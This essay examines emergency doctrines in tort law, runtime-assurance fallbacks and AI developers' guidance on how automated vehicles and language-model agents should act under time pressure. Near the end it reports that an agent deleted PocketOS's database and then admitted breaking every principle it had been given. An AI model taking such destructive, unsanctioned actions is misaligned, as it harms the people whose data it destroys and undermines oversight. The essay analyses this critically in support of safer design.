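The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of case law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under Section 296 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an emergency that requires a rapid decision is one factor in judging whether someone's choice was reasonable. According to the official comment, a person who must decide quickly cannot accurately predict the result of each option, so a choice that turns out badly was not necessarily improper. Someone who reacts well can still be liable for having caused the emergency. Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third)* is shorter but also treats an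 emergency as a circumstance to consider when judging whether a person was reasonably careful.

Courts generally require the following before a judge may give the instruction:

- The danger was real, or reasonably seemed to be.
- The person's own negligence did not help to cause it.
- It arose without warning and left no time to reflect.

A Pennsylvania court held in 1988 that a judge should not have given the sudden emergency instruction in favour of a driver involved in a ten-mile pursuit. Even a person who meets the conditions for the instruction must still have acted as a reasonable person would in that emergency.

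### A swerve into an uninvolved driver

In November 1990, Elmo Knutson was driving north in Phoenix, Arizona, when Theresa Magnusson pulled out of a shopping centre and drove toward him in his lane. Knutson accelerated and swerved left to avoid a head-on collision. He crossed the double yellow line and hit a pickup, seriously injuring its driver, Bruce Myhaver, who had no part in creating the danger.

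Myhaver and his wife sued both drivers. Magnusson settled, and the case against Knutson went to trial. The judge told the jurors that they could find Knutson not negligent if he had faced an emergency through no negligence of his own and had acted reasonably to avoid harm to himself or others, even if another course looked better in hindsight. The jury found him not liable.

The Supreme Court of Arizona upheld the judgment in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997). There was no evidence that Knutson had driven carelessly beforehand, and drivers do not ordinarily have to anticipate a car turning towards them in the wrong lane. The court thought his swerve was probably a reflex. It added that crossing the centre line into someone's path would almost automatically have been negligent if there had been no emergency.

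Knutson escaped one driver by endangering another, which D'Amato and colleagues' principles forbid. The principles therefore set a stricter standard for an automated vehicle than the jury applied to Knutson. But the case doesn't establish that swerving was the best choice, because the Supreme Court decided only that the trial judge had been entitled to give the instruction. A designer can learn from it that a person who swerves into an outsider is not always at fault, but that is not a sufficient reason to program a car to do the same.

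A month earlier, the Supreme Court of Arkansas had reached the opposite result in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997), which involved a similar manoeuvre. Eddie Webb was driving a logging truck when a station wagon pulled out from a side road with a stop sign. He braked, veered left across the centre line and hit the station wagon in the far lane, killing two of its occupants. He testified that he had no time to consider whether to go left or right. The family's lawyers argued that he had not been keeping a proper lookout, and that with the truck under control he could have gone right, where there was plenty of room.

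The jury cleared Webb, but the court ordered a new trial. The skid marks and the point of impact were some evidence that he had been negligent, so the judge should not have given the instruction. Myhaver lost even though, unlike the people in the station wagon, he had no part in the original danger. The appeals came out differently because of the evidence about how the defendants had been driving.

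### Losing control and recovering from it

One morning in January 2004, Michael Johnson hit an icy patch of snow on a road outside Telluride, Colorado. His car spun across the centre line and slid sideways into Richard Bedor's, injuring both men. A police officer testified that ice regularly formed there in winter, and Johnson knew there might be ice. The evidence conflicted on whether he had been speeding or drunk. The judge gave the sudden emergency instruction, and the jury found Johnson not negligent.

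The Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013), partly because losing control is not a deliberate response to an emergency. The court contrasted Johnson with drivers in two earlier cases. One had braked and jerked her car to the left when another car cut in, and the other had veered away from a bus. Both had chosen actions they might not have chosen without the emergency.

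Justice Eid replied in dissent that a driver can be negligent by failing to act as well as by acting, so the jury should have been allowed to consider whether Johnson behaved reasonably once he was sliding. Justice Boatright, also dissenting, pointed to expert testimony that Johnson had tried to correct his course. Eid's point seems right in principle. A driver who freezes may have done no worse than a reasonable person would, and an instruction limited to deliberate manoeuvres would not cover that driver.

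The Pennsylvania court required a spontaneous reaction and the Colorado court a deliberate one. The two requirements are consistent if they mean that the driver must have chosen an action, such as braking or steering, without time to compare alternatives. An automated vehicle fits this description poorly. It resembles Johnson on the ice if its planning software freezes and the car carries on, and it differs from Knutson if the software has time to compare several paths before picking one.

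The excuse also ends when the emergency does. In *Knapp v. Stanford* (1980), as the Supreme Court of Arizona recounts, a Mississippi driver swerved right, off the road, to avoid an oncoming car in his lane. After the car passed, he swerved back to the left and lost control. The Supreme Court of Mississippi held that the sudden-emergency instruction did not apply, because the emergency was over when he crashed. By the same reasoning, if a database agent deletes enough files to keep the server running and then keeps deleting to be safe, the emergency would not excuse the later deletions.

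### Why some courts dropped the instruction

The Mississippi court also told judges to stop giving the instruction altogether, and Arkansas and Colorado later did the same. The Colorado court thought the instruction was no longer much use. Most states, including Colorado, have replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which divides fault between the parties by percentage, so injured people rarely need protection from the old rule. The ordinary instructions already refer to what a careful person would do "under the same or similar circumstances", and an emergency is one of those circumstances.

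The court also thought the instruction misled juries. Jurors had no definition of an emergency, and they might infer that the judge had already found that there was one and that the defendant did not cause it. They might also think that a person in an emergency owed less care, or focus on the last few seconds and overlook earlier speeding or drinking. Boatright replied that the same court had considered these concerns in 1991 and rejected them as unfounded assumptions about jurors.

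Where courts have abolished the sudden emergency instruction, juries can still consider how little time someone had to react. A Colorado driver can still argue that there was no time to think, but the judge no longer singles out this argument when instructing the jury.

West Virginia's highest court kept the instruction but limited it in a decision on two appeals. In one, Ray Moran was driving home from a coal mine in freezing rain when he saw two trucks that appeared to block the road. He panicked, braked, downshifted and slid into one of them. The trial judge refused to give the instruction, and the jury put all the fault on Moran. In the other, a driver hit Deborah Fletcher as she crossed a street before dawn. The judge gave the instruction, and the jury put 60% of the fault on Fletcher.

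The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia upheld both results and set rules for later trials. Judges should give the sudden emergency instruction only rarely, for emergencies that nobody would have anticipated and that left little or no time to think, and not for sudden situations that a prudent driver expects. When they do give it, they must include it in the instructions on dividing fault, as one factor to consider, rather than as a separate instruction. The jury may then decide that the person who faced the emergency bears none of the fault, a reduced share or all of it.

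A reduced share is a useful option in cases involving AI. If a company's car had only half a second to react, a court can take that into account without excusing the company completely.

### Staying, swerving and rescuing

None of these courts gave the default course priority. The notes to California's standard jury instructions on driving quote a 1959 decision, *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*. D'Amato and colleagues report that, under this decision, ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid the collision. Texas's highest criminal court has held that leaving one's lane is not an offence when it is prudent, for example to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

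Staying put can be reasonable too. West Virginia's court had earlier approved the emergency instruction for a motorist who could not drive forward off a railway crossing, failed to reverse and was hit by a train. But a company whose car brakes in its lane cannot assume that this default protects it. An injured pedestrian's lawyer will ask whether the next lane was empty, and a recording from the car's sensors may show whether it was.

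Negligence law requires drivers to take reasonable care towards the people on the road, not to minimise total harm. D'Amato and colleagues find nothing in traffic codes or appeal decisions that obliges anyone to consider the overall social impact of a crash. A jury might accept any of several manoeuvres as reasonable. One can therefore argue that a car acting on its best estimate is driving reasonably, but not that the law already requires it to act that way.

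American law favours inaction in one respect, because a stranger generally has no duty to rescue anyone. Someone who walks past a drowning child is not usually liable, however easy the rescue would have been. Exceptions apply to people who created the danger, have already begun a rescue or have a special relationship with the victim, as a school has with its pupils.

This rule rarely helps a company whose car is about to hit someone. The car's own movement endangers the pedestrian, so failing to brake or steer is careless driving rather than a failure to rescue. The rule matters more in Woollard's case of the motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd, where the automated car did not create the danger. Its owner would probably have no legal duty to put the car in the motorcyclist's way, even if the car were empty. Woollard suggests that regulators could require the car to intervene, but that would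 therefore mean changing the law.

For the database, the answer depends on what each company has agreed to do. A firm contracted to look after the server has taken on a duty that a firm with incidental access doesn't have. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so a dispute about unpaid invoices would probably depend on the contract. Negligence would matter much more if the database served an ambulance dispatcher and a patient died.

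### When a justified choice still costs money

In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through or broke. Wind and waves threw the ship repeatedly against the dock, causing damage that the jury put at $500. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

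*Vincent* is a standard example of necessity, which permits someone to use or damage another person's property to avoid a greater loss. The case treats whether an agent may impose spillover as a separate question from who should pay for it. Suppose a database agent saves its company's server by deleting files that belong to another firm. Under the reasoning in *Vincent*, the deletion might be justified, but the company would still owe the other firm for the files. Compensation would partly address Woollard's concern about imposing on people who own what the agent sacrifices, at least where money can replace the files.

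*Vincent* applies less clearly when people are injured. It involved property damaged to save other property, and Knutson owed Myhaver nothing even though he too had protected himself by harming someone else. One difference is that Knutson's swerve was probably a reflex, whereas the crew kept choosing to hold the ship in place. A vehicle that calculates a swerve is more like the crew. Someone could therefore argue that its owner should compensate the person it hits, even if swerving was reasonable, but a court would have to extend *Vincent* well beyond its facts to agree.

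The Minnesota court said that if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. A rule like this could distort an operator's choice of default for a fleet of cars. If the operator had to pay when a car reasonably swerved into someone, but not when it reasonably braked and hit someone, braking would be cheaper even where it did more harm. Making the operator pay in both cases would remove this incentive to favor braking.

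Necessity can also be a defence to a charge of breaking the law. According to D'Amato and colleagues, Florida's standard instructions require an imminent threat of significant harm that the defendant did not intentionally cause. The defendant must also have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. A car that crosses a double yellow line into an empty lane to miss a child clearly prevents more harm than it causes. If the car moves into a lane outside its sensors' range, nobody can judge the harm beforehand, and a court may treat the manoeuvre as negligent.

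D'Amato and colleagues add that a car should break a traffic rule to avoid injuring someone, even if the car caused the emergency and its maker will lose the sudden-emergency defence as a result. Fault in creating the emergency affects who pays afterwards, but it is no reason for the car to injure someone.

### Whether makers of AI systems can plead haste

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so in practice the question is whether its maker or operator can rely on the sudden emergency doctrine. The main argument against allowing this is that a self-driving car's designers, unlike the car itself, had plenty of time to decide how it should respond. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, add that engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and others have to agree on that decision.

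In Davnall's view, this removes the reason courts are lenient towards hurried drivers. The designers' decision also applies to every car built to the design, so a manufacturer that programs the swerve Knutson chose for one oncoming car is choosing it for thousands of future emergencies.

Nyholm and Smids also note a reviewer's suggestion that planners and drivers may deserve different standards. Minimising expected deaths may be a sensible aim when choosing how cars should behave, but a harsh standard for judging a frightened person's reaction afterwards. If so, verdicts about human drivers are weak evidence of what designers ought to do. The jurors who forgave Knutson were judging a man who had no time to think, and they might judge a written plan to do the same thing quite differently.

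The law also requires people to anticipate some emergencies, because an unusual event can still be foreseeable. *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, a treatise that several of these courts quote, says that drivers must be ready for people and obstacles suddenly appearing in the road. A driver who sees a child on the curb may have to expect the child to dash out. In an earlier Arizona case, *Rosen v. Knaub*, a truck hit a sixteen-year-old who was skateboarding at night. The state's Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to tell the jury that drivers need not anticipate children suddenly appearing under ordinary circumstances.

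The collision in Santa Monica, where a child crossed the road near a school at drop-off time, is close to the treatise's example. A court might well have refused to give the emergency instruction for a human driver in the Waymo's place. The refusal would direct attention to how fast and how carefully the driver approached, which NHTSA also chose to investigate, but it would not make the driver negligent. Very few road emergencies will be unforeseeable to a company with thousands of hours of recorded driving to study.

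A reasonable objection is that planning cannot cover everything. In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) want to write standards of behaviour for automated vehicles, but they accept that no library of standards could include every scenario. The problem is worse for language-model agents. Someone at a car company probably decided what the car does when a pedestrian steps out, but it is unlikely that anyone at an AI developer decided whether an agent should delete a folder named "exports_old" when a customer's disk will be full in 90 seconds.

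Computation also takes time, so a system may have to act on an unfinished calculation, much as a driver may have to act on a glance. Davnall concedes that no computer works instantly but denies that this excuses imprecision when people assess the result. That seems too strict if it means that a car must perform as though it had unlimited time, since no design could meet that standard. But makers can choose how fast a system they use. A developer that gives a slow model a task with short deadlines, after tests like Realtime-Bench have shown how badly models can do in real time, has chosen to accept some of the time pressure.

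On balance, the argument against letting makers use the doctrine is persuasive, though they lose less than it first appears. Ordinary negligence law already accounts for what a reasonable designer could have foreseen and prevented, so a maker facing a truly novel accident can argue that no careful company would have planned for it, without claiming to have been in a hurry. Designers can also decide in advance how a system should respond to something it does not recognise, and a jury can judge whether that general response was reasonable. Unlike the maker, the engineer who wakes to the disk alert with a minute left could still ask a court to take the haste into account.

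### Proposals for automated vehicles and AI agents

If courts judge the maker's conduct, they need a way to tell a careful design from a careless one. Kraus and colleagues propose comparing an automated vehicle with a "reasonable AV" rather than a human driver. Automated vehicles may predict movements better than people during high-speed manoeuvres, which could make them more culpable for a crash, but they may be worse at interpreting a cyclist's attempt to make eye contact before crossing.

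Their test uses a formula that courts associate with the judge Learned Hand. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, a careful person takes the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Kraus and colleagues work through two cases in which a child chases a ball into the road. In a quiet neighbourhood, the burden of stopping abruptly when the ball appears, rather than carrying on, is 28,000 units, against an expected loss of about 1.16 million. On a busy highway, the vehicle behind would run into the stopping car and might kill its passengers. This raises the burden to about 1.88 million, more than the expected loss of about 868,000. They conclude that only the first accident was foreseeable, so the maker could be liable only for that one.

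Most of the burden in the highway example is the harm that stopping would itself cause. The test is therefore close to acting on the best estimate, with harm from stopping and harm from continuing given equal weight. The numbers are still hard to estimate, though a court has more time to do it. "Unforeseeable" is an odd name for the highway result, because the child may be easy to foresee and the car is excused because stopping would be more dangerous. Lawyers more often use the formula to decide whether someone took reasonable care, and the example makes more sense that way.

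Foreseeability will matter in other ways, because makers may argue that nobody could have predicted what their system did. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a hypothetical accident much like Knutson's. A human driver swerves at an automated car for fun, to see how it will react, and the car moves into the next lane and hits an innocent third party. The developer might argue that the driver's swerve was a superseding cause, an intervening event so unforeseeable that it relieves earlier actors of liability.

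According to the note, this argument will seldom succeed completely. Courts increasingly ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site, injuring a worker. The court still let the jury decide whether the contractor should have protected the site better. By this reasoning, the prankster and the developer would probably share the fault. In states that keep joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole sum from the developer, who would then have to pursue the prankster for the prankster's share.

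Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, would go further for agents that carry out many steps with little or no supervision. Developers often build systems whose reasoning is hard to inspect because those systems perform better. Abungu argues that this is a choice, and that it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they engineered. Abungu concludes that courts should treat broad categories of harm, such as physical injury from a malfunctioning or misaligned agent, as foreseeable when deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer took reasonable care and whether its conduct was sufficiently connected to the injury.

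In an emergency case, the proposal would stop a developer from getting the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have predicted that the agent would switch off a particular machine in a hospital. It would not settle whether the agent's design was careless. Its weak point is the assumption that developers simply choose opacity. If no transparent system can do the same work, the developer may have had to choose between an opaque agent and none, and a jury would have to decide whether deploying the agent was reasonable at all. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the firm whose invoices the database agent deleted.

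Other scholars Abungu discusses favour smaller changes. Gabriel Weil wants judges to hold developers liable where the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law needs only targeted refinements. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure what courts will do, and two judges could well disagree about the same accident.

Injured people may also avoid some of these questions by suing under product liability, which concerns defects in what a company sells. Abungu cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 decision by a federal court in Florida, as one sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products. In a design defect claim, a manufacturer could still point out that its car had only half a second to respond, but the victim could answer that a better design would have made the car respond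 differently in that time.

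## Fixing the fallback before the emergency

A car with half a second to respond cannot work out much, so its designers have to make most of the decision in advance. Engineers who build aircraft and automated vehicles often choose and test a fallback before any emergency, so that the system only has to recognise when to use it.

A fallback chosen before the emergency becomes the default action, and it can be a forceful one. Many American F-16 fighters carry a system called Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out in a hard turn. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The manoeuvre is violent, but it is the conservative choice because the alternative is a crash and engineers have tested the system thoroughly.

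A tested fallback avoids two difficulties of the earlier approaches. Engineers choose the response because it is safe rather than because it changes little, so the objection that doing nothing may be dangerous is weaker. The system also doesn't have to compare expected harms during the emergency. But designers have to know in advance which response will be safe, which is hard even when the response is to stop a car.

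### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition comes from J3016, the engineering society SAE International's document on levels of driving automation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to make a crash less likely when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition by a minimal risk manoeuvre. At level 4, the system has to manage this without a human driver. The September 2026 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2026), briefly describes level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

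The right manoeuvre depends on the vehicle and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town might halt immediately if its forward laser sensor is damaged. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

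A "minimal risk" condition can still be dangerous, because the standard depends on what the vehicle can do after a failure. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives the example of a car that hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in a lane of moving traffic may be the best this car can do, so it counts as a minimal risk condition, even though a car with spare sensors could have reached the shoulder.

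The Center proposes two terms in place of one. The attainable condition is the one the damaged system can reach, and the expected condition is the one it should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. After the deer strike they differ, which shows that the driving system has failed. Without a distinction like this, a badly designed car always meets the standard, because it always reaches the best condition it can.

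The newest international rules leave much of this open. In June 2026 a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 was still pending in early December. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months of July 30, 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

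These texts use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a vendor's summary, explains that some systems rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over when prompted. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must enter a mitigated risk condition on its own.

The requirements determine when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes proposed guidance under which the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and might be in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, points out that manufacturers need not report a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does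 not define one. British officials submitted a list of open questions about the definition for a meeting in October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Several members of Brettin's team had earlier concluded that even the simplest fallback, braking in a straight line, could be unsafe for a remotely driven car that loses its connection. They simulated this stop on a town road with another vehicle behind the car, varying how hard the car braked and how fast the following driver reacted.

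All these rules are about a vehicle that can no longer continue its trip. A pedestrian stepping into the road is a different kind of emergency, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an older regulation on automated lane keeping, treats it separately. Under it, the vehicle performs a minimum risk manoeuvre after a severe failure or when the driver fails to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent it.

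The lane-keeping regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". The system must therefore swerve into an empty lane when nothing else will work, but the regulation doesn't specify what it should do when every option would hit somebody. That gap is easier to accept here than in most driving rules because the regulation covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited.

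### Handing control to something simpler

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, which lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It combines the complex controller with a simple backup controller and a monitor, and works as follows:

1. Engineers work out a set of states *R* from which the backup can always keep the system safe, and verify this by proof or testing.
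2. The complex controller runs the system. At regular intervals, the monitor predicts every state the system could be in by the time the backup could take effect, if the monitor waited until its next check.
3. If all of those states are in *R*, the complex controller carries on.
4. If any of them is outside *R*, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.
5. The complex controller may resume once the system is well inside *R* again.

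The monitor only has to check whether the backup could still rescue the system, which is much easier than judging whether the complex controller is choosing well. The complex controller can therefore be a neural network whose reasoning nobody understands.

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at a steady speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup is to brake at a rate *b*. If *t* is the time between checks plus the delay before the brakes work, the backup must take over when the distance to the obstacle falls to

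*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, with a delay *t* of 0.4 seconds before it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, covers 4 metres during the delay and 10 while braking, so it needs 14 metres to stop. At 15 metres per second it needs 28.5 metres. Until an obstacle is that close, the complex controller can look for a better solution, such as changing lanes.

The guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts inside *R*. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of the car when it is travelling at 10 metres per second, the car is outside *R*. Braking still helps, but the car hits the pedestrian at nearly 8 metres per second. To prevent this, the monitor has to treat a gap between parked cars as a place where someone might appear, and slow the car beforehand. At 7 metres per second, the same car would stop just in time. Runtime assurance therefore protects the pedestrian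 more by limiting the approach speed than by choosing between braking and swerving once the pedestrian appears.

For the failing database, the fallback could be a short script that pauses the runaway job. Suppose the script takes up to 10 seconds to pause the job and the monitor checks the disk every 5 seconds. At 100 megabytes per second, the job can write 1.5 gigabytes in those 15 seconds, so the script must run once free space falls to 1.5 gigabytes. The agent then has 75 of its 90 seconds to find something better. If the job might double its speed, the threshold should be 3 gigabytes, which leaves the agent 60 seconds at the current speed.

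A slower fallback has to start earlier. If the only verified response is to move files to another disk, which takes two minutes, the monitor should have acted when 12.5 gigabytes were left. At 9 gigabytes, it is too late. Designers can also enlarge *R* in advance, for example by keeping a 20-gigabyte file of no value on the disk. Deleting it adds 200 seconds.

A badly timed automatic rescue can itself cause a crash. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment to act, so it rarely takes over from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. This ranking resembles the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, but a designer can also defend it on practical grounds, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering.

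The case for runtime assurance is strong for problems like these, where the danger can be measured and one response nearly always works. It is weaker when the system has several fallbacks and must classify the situation before choosing one, as the Cruise vehicle had to.

### Rules on safe states and uninvolved people

In 2017, Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules, one of which requires a vehicle in an emergency to enter a safe condition without human assistance. The Commission thought a common definition of that condition desirable, and the debate over the UN texts shows that regulators are still working on one.

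Other rules require the vehicle to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. An empty car might therefore have to steer into an empty parked van to spare a child, which D'Amato and colleagues' principles seem to forbid. But those who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people, so the vehicle may not swerve into the person on the pavement to save its own passengers.

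The Commission was less definite about whether the number of victims should matter. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It also held that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Designers still have to choose a response, even if it is only braking in the lane.

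The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies a similar idea to other systems. Once its requirements for high-risk systems take effect, the people who oversee such a system will have to be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Cutting the power would not satisfy this requirement if it left a machine or a set of records in a dangerous condition. The Act would probably not treat an agent that looks after an ordinary company's database as high-risk, but it does list systems for dispatching emergency services as high-risk.

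The Act's requirement is useful even where it doesn't apply, because it prompts designers to define what "stopped" means for their system. For a car, it means standing still somewhere sensible, while for a database agent it might mean that no command is left half executed, the server is running or can restart, and an engineer can see what the agent changed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

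Language-model agents rarely have a verified backup controller. Their developers rely heavily on written guidance used in training and leave customers to add technical limits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec take different approaches to side effects and to when an agent should ask or stop.

Stopping for human input during a long task can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay. Claude can ask a question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic wants special caution with destructive actions, because mistakes by an autonomous agent can spread further. It considers the moment just before such an action the time when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude notices that nobody knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly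 close or seek a person's attention.

OpenAI relies more on an agreement made beforehand. In a September 2025 revision, it added a "scope of autonomy", which defines the subgoals an agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the agent should ask for clarification. The scope can also include a timer or a condition that stops the work until someone approves more. It can be explicit or implied by the context, and the agent must stay within it unless the user agrees to a change. OpenAI also wants agents to avoid unexpected side effects, especially irreversible ones. When two of OpenAI's highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

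That last rule makes sense for a chatbot, which can usually do nothing by not answering. It is less clearly safe for an agent that is partway through moving a database's files, since stopping would leave some files in the old location and some in the new one.

Suppose the database agent's only instruction is to keep the server healthy, and it could pause the runaway job, move files or delete them. Following the constitution, it would send the alert with a specific question, such as whether it may delete the exports folder. While waiting, it would check which files are in use. Pausing the job is easy to undo and serves the purpose of its instruction, so it could probably do this without a reply. Anthropic wants a person to confirm actions like deleting files that have no backup. If nothing else would work and nobody answered, the agent should most likely let the disk fill, because the server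 can recover from that and the files might be gone for good.

Under the Model Spec, the agent would first consider its scope. An instruction to keep the server healthy may well imply permission to pause a job that threatens the server, but hardly permission to destroy another team's data. The agent should therefore ask before deleting anything and leave the files alone if it gets no answer.

The two documents therefore lead to much the same behaviour in the ordinary case. The choice is harder if the database serves an ambulance dispatcher and a crash could lead to someone's death. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm is, which partly supports deleting the files. It also puts great weight on staying within limits that people have sanctioned, which counts against deletion. The Model Spec's limit on scope is firmer, so an agent following it would find the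 deletion harder to justify. Neither company has given its models a number like *k* or a threshold like *T*, and reasonable readers could disagree about what either document requires here.

The people who run the database can apply the engineers' method with one instruction in ordinary language: if free space falls to 1.5 gigabytes and nobody has replied, pause the newest job. This would remove most of the uncertainty, and an agent following either document should then pause the job.

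But an agent can ignore an instruction, so an instruction alone is not a verified fallback. After deleting PocketOS's database, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. A script that pauses the job at 1.5 gigabytes will run regardless of what the model decides, and a permission system can block the deletion of files that have no backup. Where a simple technical limit is enough, it is a better safeguard than a sentence in a prompt. Written guidance is more useful for tasks that scripts handle badly, such as explaining the problem to an engineer or noticing that the alert went to someone who has left the company.

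### Causes nobody foresaw

A fixed response may not suit the emergency that occurs. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might have to start a minimal risk manoeuvre. Many are foreseeable, such as a failed power supply, flash ice or a passenger interfering with the controls. But the list also has a separate category for causes the designers had not considered, including combinations of events that nobody had imagined.

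They then took five of the reasons and, with up to eight knowledgeable participants, used a series of yes-or-no questions to trace what might happen next. In most cases, the vehicle could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went outside the conditions it was designed for. A stop on the shoulder could also become unsafe later as the traffic changed. This was a brainstorming exercise and gives no failure rates, but it shows that even a familiar fallback needs more planning than an instruction to pull over provides.

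Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should not drive on a road where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable place, even if it can normally handle that road. Brettin and colleagues propose a similar limit for remote control. In their example, a remote operator guides an automated vehicle through a construction site it cannot handle itself. If the connection fails halfway, neither the operator nor the automated system can reliably bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Brettin and colleagues would permit such driving only where the vehicle has a separate means of stopping adequately.

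The same applies to the database. Before a company puts an agent in charge of a server, it should test the pausing script on a copy. It might find that the paused job holds locks on tables that every other program needs, so pausing it stops the whole service. The company could then choose a different fallback before an emergency.

Designers cannot test a fallback against events that nobody imagined, but an agent that improvises has never met those events either, and it has less time than the designers had. By the earlier formula for correcting a hasty estimate, the agent should depart from a tested fallback only on strong evidence, because the fallback has a good record. Such evidence sometimes exists. For example, a car whose fallback is to stop immediately should not do so on a railway crossing. Designers can allow for this by giving the car a second fallback and a simple test for when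 to use it. But each addition makes the system harder to verify, and enough exceptions would turn the simple backup into another complex controller.

### When nobody answers

Many plans end by calling a human. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes its trip. They say a remote operator must first understand the situation inside and outside the vehicle, check that the cause of the stop has gone, and decide whether the vehicle should stay put, rejoin traffic or limp to a better place.

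Operators can be expected to make mistakes, at least until they have more experience. An operator may be watching several vehicles, and may have had nothing to do for hours before an urgent call. The operator's information comes mainly from the vehicle's own sensors, which may be what failed. Sometimes neither leaving the car where it is nor moving it is acceptable, as when a damaged car is standing in a motorway lane and might veer into the next lane if the operator tries to move it. The connection could also drop during the attempt and leave the car somewhere worse.

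Calling a human puts the time pressure on someone who may know less than the agent. The engineer who wakes to the disk alert with a minute left also has to decide in a hurry, and might approve the deletion only because the agent suggested it. Human approval is most useful once the fallback has stabilized the situation. If the script has paused the job, the engineer can spend ten minutes checking the exports folder.

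For the same reason, an emergency plan that includes asking a question also needs a fallback in case nobody replies. The German Commission's rule on safe conditions requires such a fallback for vehicles, since they must manage without human help.

### Stopping halfway

Pausing is usually the cautious choice before a task begins, but it can be reckless in the middle of one. In a text it used to train Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise concerns before it starts a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

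Suppose the database agent could prevent the crash by moving some of the database's files, but the server will not start if the move is incomplete. A crash would lose 100 hours of work, and a half-finished move would lose 500. If *p* is the chance of finishing in time, starting the move has an expected loss of 500(1 − *p*) hours, so the agent should begin only if *p* is above 80%. Once the agent is halfway through, stopping is certain to lose 500 hours. It should continue even if its chance of finishing has fallen to 30%, because continuing has an expected loss of 350 hours.

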